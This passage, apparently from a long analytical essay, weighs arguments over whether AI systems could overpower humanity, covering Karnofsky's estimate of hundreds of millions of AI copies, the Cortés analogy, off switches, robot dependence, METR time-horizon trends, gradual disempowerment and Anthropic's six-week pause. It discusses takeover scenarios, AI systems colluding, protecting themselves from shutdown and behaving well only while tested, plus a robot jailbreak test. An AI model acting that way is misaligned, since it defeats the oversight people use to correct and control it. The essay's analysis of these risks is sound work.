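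Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that human brilliance comes from communities sharing information over generations rather than from the power of individual brains. They point out that several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* adds that big innovations usually come from luck and from combining existing ideas, and seldom from reasoning out causes. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer programs design virtual objects. Individual reasoning did play an important part, but groups made more complex objects than anyone could make alone in the same time.

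This research counts against stories about one brilliant machine that outwits the world starting with nothing. It doesn't refute the comparison with animals, though. Other apes also live in groups and learn from one another, yet they have built nothing like human culture, so something about individual human minds must have mattered, if only a greater ability to learn from others. An AI system also starts with more of other people's knowledge than Burke and Wills had, because its makers train it on much of what humanity has written down.

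A large number of AI copies might therefore have both individual intelligence and a culture. Henrich and Muthukrishna list four things that help a community innovate: its size, how well its members are connected, how well they pass on knowledge, and how differently they think. AI copies would do very well on size. They would also do well on passing on knowledge, since every new copy starts with everything the model learned in training, while a person needs twenty years of upbringing and school. What one copy learns on the job is harder to share, because the copy has to write it down or its makers have to train the others on it.

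Close connections can help a group, but communities that share everything at once tend to settle on the first decent solution and stop exploring. Electric cars, for example, made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900, but they largely disappeared for a century after Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range in 1908. Derex and Boyd also found that large groups with only partial connections did best. Somebody could connect AI copies in the same way.

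Copies of a single model would probably be weakest on diversity, because they share the same training and blind spots. Diversity matters a good deal among people. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 in which people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties. Giving the copies different instructions, or using models from different companies, would add some variety, but perhaps not as much as a population with many languages, trades and upbringings has. The AI proofs of 2026 suggest that this weakness does not prevent success, at least in mathematics.

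### Several hundred million remote workers

The best-known argument that AI could defeat humanity by sheer numbers comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. (He now works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it, because his wife is its president and co-founder.) In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, he considers only whether AI systems would succeed if they attacked people, not why they would attack. He assumes that each system can do only what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

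The argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies:

copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year.

Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. With as much computation as training took, the developer could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more chips, which might take their number into the billions.

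The estimate depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train the first such system. If training took only 10²⁶ operations and running a copy took as much computation as before, there would be about 32,000 copies, the population of a small town. The number could be higher, since a developer might own many more chips than it used for training. But the claim that AI would rival humanity in numbers from the first day depends on training requiring an extremely large amount of computation.

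Large numbers don't by themselves give a group power either. Several hundred million office workers with no army don't rule the countries they live in. Karnofsky compares the AI copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People on Earth would be right to worry about that population, but they might also cut its connection.

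Karnofsky's better reply is that people will give AI the resources it lacks. AI labour is profitable, so he expects companies to put AI systems to work throughout the economy, possibly in control of large numbers of robots and weapons. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says people would keep putting a helpful system in charge of more and more. A system can gain authority this way without outwitting anybody. Lee is right that AI would start with nothing, but this matters much less if its owners keep giving it resources.

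Lee recognized the danger in 2023 and proposed "physicalism", his term for keeping people in control of the physical world. He wanted power plants and pipelines on networks separate from the internet, and caution about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones. He found the record of past cyberattacks reassuring. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, but utility workers bypassed the computers and restored it within hours. Lee thought that even if such attacks became a hundred times more common and ten times more damaging, they would remain only a nuisance.

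That recovery required workers who knew how to run the grid by hand. Companies automate partly to avoid paying such workers, so automation weakens this protection as it gives AI systems more control. Lee's policy could work, but only if companies and armies turn down a lot of profitable or useful automation.

### Cortés and his allies

People who think an AI system could start small and win sometimes cite Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire. Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, surrendered in August 1521.

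Cortés had many local allies. Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* reports that the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to his 500 men. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Aztec empire would not have fallen without such allies. By the final siege, fewer than 1% of the attackers were Spaniards, according to the historian Matthew Restall in Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021). The Spaniards couldn't simply command their allies. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, tens of thousands of allies went home and returned only when the city was clearly losing.

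Historians disagree about what else mattered. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) treats technology as central, including ships, horses and navigation tools as well as steel and gunpowder. She attributes the Spaniards' better technology to the longer history of farming in Europe and Asia, not to greater intelligence. Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) reviews eight books that give more weight to alliances. He calls it misleading even to ask how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. One of the books plays down technology and disease in the conquest of Peru, where Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. In Tenochtitlan, though, the defenders were also dying of hunger and smallpox.

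None of these historians thinks the Spaniards won because they were cleverer, so Cortés's conquest is poor evidence that intelligence brings power. It better supports the claim that outsiders can end up ruling a country by joining a war between its inhabitants. Carballo explains that victors in central Mexico usually taxed the people they defeated and otherwise left them alone. The Tlaxcalans expected something similar from the Spaniards, but the Spaniards wanted to rule directly. A government that relied on an AI system to defeat a rival could similarly misjudge what the system would do afterwards.

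The comparison is also reassuring in some ways. Cortés had a kingdom behind him that could send more ships, whereas a rogue AI system might have no such support. The conquest was slow, too. Restall counts another 26 years of military campaigns after the siege, and the Tlaxcalans kept some self-government for the rest of the century. People remember Cortés because he won, so we can't infer from his story how often such attempts succeed.

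### "We can switch it off"

Karnofsky accepts that the possibility of a shutdown would make a takeover harder. He thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to protect itself, but he doesn't prove this.

One reply is that people may come to depend on an AI system too much to switch it off, even if it does nothing cunning to stop them. If a single company runs a system it can do without, a worried manager can turn it off and lose a day's work. But if hospitals, banks and food deliveries all rely on the system, turning it off could kill people. Those in charge would have to be confident that the danger was real before they accepted that harm, and several governments might have to act together. Anyone who doubted the danger would have a strong reason to keep their own copies running.

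The off switch is therefore most useful early on. Companies and governments could make it useful for longer by keeping trained staff and older equipment in reserve, as hospitals keep backup generators. But they would have to pay for this every year, even when nothing went wrong.

### "It needs us to keep the power on"

Lee points out that large numbers of workers constantly repair the electricity grid and the internet, though both seem automatic to the people who use them. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, and so would any AI system that ran on it. In 2023 Lee knew of few if any robots that could fix an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and robots also need people to repair them. He concluded that any AI takeover would take decades. One reader of his later essay wondered whether expansion would be slow too, with a superintelligence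 having to spend ten years fighting the planning system for another 100 gigawatts of power, as any other data-centre developer would.

Robots have improved since then. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable of its kind. DeepMind tried it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the success rates:

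| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

The model also helped a humanoid robot sort parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the right order, with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes this as a proof of concept and notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or whether it kept pace with the line.

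A 96% success rate is impressive for one task but too low for long repairs. A robot that completes each step 96% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a twenty-step job only 44% of the time. Replacing a power line in a storm is also much harder than sorting brackets indoors. In late 2026 AI systems still depend almost completely on human labour. But a jump from 0% to 93% between one model and the next makes it risky to assume, as Lee did in 2023, that this will remain true for decades.

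More robots would also give hackers or a rogue AI system more machines to seize. DeepMind released a test of whether an attacker can trick a robot's AI into doing something dangerous by disguising the request. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of these attempts, up from 82% for an earlier model. One attempt in 200 still succeeded, and attackers can try many times.

An AI system that depends on human labour has a strong reason not to kill everyone before robots can replace them. This is why the system in the Sable story first weakens humanity without wiping it out. But a system can depend on people and still rule them. Kings depended on farmers for food, and the Spaniards in Mexico depended on local people for food, guides and most of their soldiers. Workers can use this dependence to gain power only if enough of them refuse to work at the same time, and they may not if the system pays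 well or if most of them don't know whom they are working for. The need for human labour is therefore good evidence against early extinction but much weaker evidence against a permanent loss of control.

### "Other AIs will help us resist"

Lee expects billions of AI systems with many different goals, so a rogue system would have to defeat people who also had AI help. The cybersecurity researcher Matthew Middelsteadt told him that defenders could use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers look for. Karnofsky's emphasis on the number of AI copies supports this view. If a rogue system runs on 10% of the world's chips and loyal systems run on the other 90%, the defenders can run nine times as many copies. Karnofsky said in the 2025 interview that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in the past, and that responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and counter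 rogue ones.

AIs can protect people from other AIs only if they are loyal to people. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies doesn't protect people if the companies' AI systems all have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with one another. By 2025 he thought coordination might be one of the main obstacles for AI systems at different companies, but he still expected serious trouble if nearly all of them wanted power, even for different reasons.

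Rival companies' systems would be safer helpers than copies of the rogue system, but they might be weaker. The defenders' greater numbers could make up for a small gap in ability, but perhaps not for one that keeps widening because the rogue system is speeding up its own development.

To stop a fast attack, even loyal AI helpers would need access to the networks, weapons and power stations that people are trying to protect, and permission to act before a person has checked their decisions. If their owners have misjudged their loyalty, that access will give a hostile system the physical control it lacked.

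Karnofsky therefore thinks the period when AI is only about as capable as people matters greatly. If companies can make takeover nearly impossible during that period, they could use AI systems for safety research before anyone builds a superintelligence. He thinks even a few months might yield millions of person-years of work.

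## Will society have time to notice and adapt?

The few months that Karnofsky hopes to use are one part of a larger dispute about time. Plenty of people accept that AI could become dangerous and still expect society to cope, because it coped with electricity, cars and nuclear power. Their objection to the scenarios has three parts:

1. Powerful AI will spread slowly, because companies and governments take years to change how they work.
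2. Small failures will come before large ones and show people what needs fixing.
3. Institutions will respond with repairs, rules and new habits, as they did to earlier technologies.

Whether this is enough depends on the adaptation time, which is the time between the first signs of a danger and the point at which nobody can contain it any longer. Society copes if

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < adaptation time.

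If AI spreads slowly, society will probably have a long time to adapt. Early failures help people notice the danger sooner, and competent institutions shorten the time it takes to respond. Whether a government acts in time also depends on how fast the danger develops, so a slow response can be enough and a quick one may still be too late.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of doom are too unreliable for governments to use, give the fullest version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to mean that it will change the world over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

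Their argument separates invention, application and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Application, which they call innovation, turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products into everyday and institutional use. An invention can arrive suddenly, but application and diffusion are each limited in how fast they can happen. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise factories' productivity. Productivity rose once owners had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

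People are slow to apply AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours because losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which provides better data. This took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real streets. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so each may have to learn separately how to use AI.

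Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk comes from putting AI to use, so they expect the same obstacles to protect people. A system has to do well in less important jobs before anyone gives it an important one. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

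They also think markets and regulators punish carelessness. Uber's driverless-car unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Regulators can also move fast after a clear failure. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Five weeks later, regulators approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares.

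Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it comes from. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for defending computer networks. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because one leak or one cheaper training method would defeat it. But they admit that some of their proposals, such as the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one were built.

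They acknowledge that their case leaves out military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. This is a large gap, since armies may be the institutions most willing to give AI systems dangerous powers early. An army that waits for proof of safety may lose to an enemy that doesn't.

### How quickly AI is spreading

Evidence from software supports the claim that diffusion is slow, even though AI has progressed furthest in programming and software needs no factory. In a 2026 note on Substack, Narayanan recalls that a year earlier many people expected the output of software companies to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since roughly reached that point, but they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether the people who use the software are better off. He expects the same in other office work. He thinks people will hand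 over every task they can specify, but the parts that nobody can specify will still need a human and will limit the overall speed, as Amdahl's formula describes for experiments.

Regulators can also slow a technology down, as they did with driverless cars. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. This fits how Narayanan and Kapoor say early failures should work, because one serious accident stopped a careless company while more cautious ones carried on. But California could act so quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate, and most AI software doesn't need one.

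Estimates of how fast AI is spreading also depend on what people count. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that many people who try a chatbot barely use it. Both points are fair, but light use could still turn into heavy use within a few years, as it did with smartphones.

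More important for catastrophe, some dangers don't depend on diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. They answer that the two views rest on different arguments, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse instead relies on defenders being able to keep up with attackers.

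AI companies are another exception, because they can use a new model on the day they finish training it, with employees eager to try it and no customers to persuade. If AI speeds up AI research, the effect will appear inside a few companies long before it changes ordinary offices. Slow diffusion elsewhere would still give people some protection, because a hostile system inside such a company would find few robots, weapons or power stations under AI control.

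### How quickly AI is improving

METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, mostly on software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 196 days (six and a half months) over its whole record, so progress has sped up.

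The measure works best on tasks with a clear right answer, which are also the tasks companies can most easily train models on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement on which models did worse. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him. The results are consistent with Narayanan's claim that the hardest parts of a job to automate are the ones nobody can specify, though METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score.

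A second METR study looked at whether AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that it found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also thought much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way.

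The study changed some forecasts sharply. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had described a scenario in which one company automates its own research during 2027 and has a superintelligence by about the end of that year. It had two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The dates have since moved in both directions. In early 2026 Kokotajlo did not expect AI to replace a company's programmers until late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that by April he had brought this forward to mid-2028.

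In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they say that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR's study implied. They deserve credit for changing their forecasts, but a model that was so far off in August may also be wrong in November. Their new dates also depend mostly on one study of one company, and most of the study's best evidence is secret.

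### Why takeoff speed is so hard to settle

Someone can accept that AI is heading towards superintelligence and still doubt that it will get there quickly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. The objection that society will have time to adapt requires only that the view about speed be wrong.

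A simple calculation shows why people who look at the same trend can disagree so much about speed. Suppose the next doubling of some ability takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time for *n* doublings is

3.6 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*) months,

or simply 3.6 × *n* months if *r* is exactly 1. Ten doublings then take 36 months if the pace is steady. If AI speeds up its own development so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 16 months, and any number of doublings would fit into 18. If each doubling is 10% slower because easy improvements run out, ten take about 57 months. No real process doubles without limit, so the formula must fail eventually. But a modest change in *r*, which nobody can measure well, separates a takeoff of little more than a year from one of nearly five.

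Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks *r* could be below 1. She writes that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Narayanan disputes the extrapolation. He argues that individual scientists have become more productive for decades while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas. Progress is also visible only in retrospect, so a company could mistake activity for progress. This is plausible given what happened in software. However, METR measured what new models could do, which is closer to real progress than lines of code are.

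Even Narayanan makes an exception for what he calls "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its own successor without people. He thinks human involvement keeps people in control, that this loop could remove that involvement, and that regulating the loop is more useful than regulating superintelligence. He and the AI Futures Project disagree about how likely the loop is, but they agree that society's usual ways of adapting might not work if it happened.

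### Doublings and deadlines

Laws and safety standards take time to write, and the systems they cover keep changing in the meantime. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After a postponement that The National Law Review reported in July 2026, the Act's main duties for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal.

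The table shows how the present time horizon of 27 hours would grow before a rule took effect, under METR's latest doubling time and its earlier one. A working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Time to make and apply the rule | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks, as after the flash crash | 34 hours | 31 hours |
| 1 year | 7 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
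| 2 years | 16 months | 9 weeks |
| 5 years | 1,400 years | 8 years |

At the faster rate, task length doubles 6.7 times in 24 months, which multiplies it by about 102. A safety standard that took two years would therefore be designed for systems that manage 27-hour tasks but would first apply to systems that manage tasks 100 times as long. At the slower rate, the factor is 13. The last row shows that anyone who writes a five-year rule for a particular level of ability is guessing. It is not a forecast, because no trend is likely to last that long.

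A system with a time horizon 100 times as long is not 100 times as dangerous. It might still fail half the time, and it would have no more access to weapons or money than people gave it. Rules also don't have to be rewritten each time AI becomes more capable. A company that must pay for the damage its products cause has a reason to be careful with every new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would let the government block a model that endangered the public. Such a law would apply to a model ten times as capable without amendment. But it would have to be in place before a dangerous model was built, and inspectors would have to understand the models they were inspecting.

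### Will people recognise a warning?

Most people who trust society to adapt expect a warning shot to alert everyone to the larger danger. The forecasters in the 2026 survey think serious accidents or attacks are likely, so some kind of warning will probably come. It is less certain that people would draw the right conclusion from it.

Institutions have learned from disasters, but often slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation as industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. Steamboat boilers had been exploding for about two decades before Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, and that law did so little that Congress passed another in 1852. Society could survive the delay because each explosion killed dozens or hundreds of people, and boilers did not become a thousand times more powerful in the meantime.

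Some failures also go unnoticed because they are hard to see. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had already adopted it widely when a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that the tool missed about two-thirds of cases at one large hospital system. Epic later overhauled it. The correction supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but the wide adoption doesn't, because they assume that people rely on a system only after it has proved reliable.

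The harms of social media are harder to notice and respond to than a car crash, which has an obvious cause and immediately damages the car company's reputation. Nobody can easily tell whether a recommendation algorithm made a teenager depressed or a country more divided. Researchers still disagree about it, and regulators have been slow to act. A warning is therefore most useful when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace. An AI system caught moving money out of a bank would provide such a warning, but a slow loss of human influence probably would not.

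Deliberate concealment is a worse problem than poor visibility, and steamboat inspectors never had to deal with it. If a system merely misunderstands its orders, tests on minor tasks will reveal the problem, because the system has no reason to behave differently when the stakes are low. A system that understood it was being tested could behave well until it had more power. Testing would then catch only the systems that hide badly, and each one caught would make developers more confident than they should be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem. Developers do have real advantages, since they can examine a system's internal workings, limit its access, and use other AI systems to monitor it.

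Yampolskiy argues against relying on learning from failure, because there would be no second chance. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse because they survive it, but if the first serious failure of a superior AI system ended human control, nobody would be in a position to write new rules. Sceptics answer that capabilities don't jump from harmless to unbeatable, so there should be intermediate systems that attempt something harmful but are too weak to succeed.

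That answer is reasonable if takeoff is slow. Suppose a system becomes able to do serious, visible damage at one level of ability and becomes unstoppable at a level 100 times higher. If ability doubled every 3.6 months, people would have about two years between those levels, and if it doubled every 6.5 months, they would have more than three and a half. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 20% less time than the last, they would have about 14 months. A patient system might not attempt any damage in that period. Useful warnings therefore depend both on gradual progress and on at least some dangerous systems being impatient or clumsy.

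### When slow change is the danger

Extra time may not be an advantage in the route to catastrophe described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), although the discussion so far has treated it as one. The paper argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small, sensible decisions, even if no AI system ever plotted against them and no single advance in AI transformed anything.

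Their argument is that these institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that mistreats too many of them gets less of both. If AI does the work and operates the weapons, and its owners pay the taxes, that need disappears. People might still vote, but governments would have much less reason to listen to them. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' goodwill, and many of them treat their citizens worse as a result.

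The loss in one area makes the others worse. A company that depends on AI can spend money lobbying for laws that favour AI, and those laws make human workers even less competitive. An individual manager can't easily stop this, because a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after companies release the systems, by controlling how society uses AI and supporting people's basic needs.

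The reply is that adapting to AI can mean relying on it more, as when a business reorganises itself around AI or a ministry lets AI draft its rules. Slow diffusion gives people more time to object, but it also makes each step small enough to accept. People might also notice what was happening and be unable to stop it, just as drivers in a traffic jam can all see the problem but none of them can clear it alone.

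The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor think the ordinary risks of AI under capitalism, such as inequality and concentrated power, are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They expect people to move into new work as AI takes over the old, and increasingly to specify and supervise what AI does. Their account of supervision weakens this answer a little. They say a person who must approve every decision will either approve them without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They instead favour monitoring, audits and automatic safety stops, which keep people in charge of the whole system but not of each decision. The two sides disagree about whether that would still count as control after thirty years of handing over decisions.

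*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, take for granted that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. A financial crash, an energy shortage or public anger could interrupt it, and unemployed people can vote against AI long before they become powerless. The criticism is fair, since events have many chances to go differently in a scenario that needs decades. But an interruption would restore people's influence only if they used it to take decisions back from AI, and by then they might have lost the skills or institutions to do so.

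So far, the economic data don't show the process well under way. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2026 that American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. But these figures measure income and jobs, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about influence, which nobody measures routinely. They call for research and data collection on it. Without such measurements, either side could be wrong for a long time before finding out.

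### A test in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately discovered flaws in part of the encryption the internet relies on, during tests of unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies told the American government before the announcement. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

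Society was unusually well prepared for this because people had spent decades preparing for quantum computers. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use. NIST, the American standards agency, asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024, before AI found the flaws. The new standards use different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect them. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, organisations would have had no agreed standard to switch to.

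It is the best recent example of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because the precaution worked against a danger its designers did not have in mind. But the standard took about eight years to produce, which supports the doubt that institutions starting from nothing can finish in time. The companies are also relying, for now, on limiting who has dangerous knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access can help in the short run, but they object to depending on it.

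The remaining step is for everyone to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish switching several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Even with money, skilled staff and complete knowledge of the problem, they need up to seven months. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan list among the least defended, will probably need longer. They all need to finish before a hostile group finds the same weaknesses. Nobody knows when that will happen, but Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead also applies to cryptography, the best prepared organisations will probably finish in time and many others may not. Switching also won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt later.

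The warning itself was confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices from December 2. One, from three federal bodies including the National Security Agency, reported no immediate and widespread threat. The agency's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. A hospital manager deciding whether to spend this year's budget on new encryption could have cited the first as a reason to wait or the second as a reason to spend.

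This was an easy test in one respect, because friendly researchers found the problem using models they controlled, and then reported it. A hostile AI system that discovered such a weakness would have no reason to announce it.

### A six-week delay

The other test is whether companies will slow down before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". This means he does not expect adaptation to keep pace by itself.

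On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

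This is encouraging for the sceptics, because a company gave up part of its lead in a fierce competition without a disaster forcing it to. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6% of its length. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when training starts. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

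The project's model gives larger effects for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

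These are medians with wide uncertainty. They also depend on companies keeping up the waiting periods throughout takeoff, whereas Anthropic has adopted its own as an experiment. A waiting period delays progress more than a late start does, because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. It also gives people time to examine a model before it is used to develop its successor.

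Anthropic wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment, so counting only the days of delay is slightly unfair to it. If that work prevented the model from being stolen, it would matter more than two or three days' delay. But the calculation shows that a delay can hurt a company and still add very little to the time society has to adapt, especially if rivals carry on.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, so he thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. A few well-used months might be plenty if alignment is fairly easy, but if it is very hard, neither a 90-day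 waiting period nor the usual slowness of institutions and markets would give people enough time.

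## Why would an AI want to harm people?

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how hard it is to align a superintelligence, but both think somebody has to do it. Many sceptics doubt that this work is necessary. They accept that people may use AI to hurt one another, but they can't see why an AI system would itself want to harm anyone.

### Four doubts about the motive

Some people think a machine can't want anything. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that it is a "category error" to imagine AI deciding to kill humanity, because AI is mathematics and code and will no more come alive than a toaster will. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues more carefully that the word "goal" misleads people. They use it both for the drives an evolved creature carries into every situation, including a deep impulse to stay alive, and for a program's narrow target, which applies in only one context. He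 thinks a program has no self to protect.

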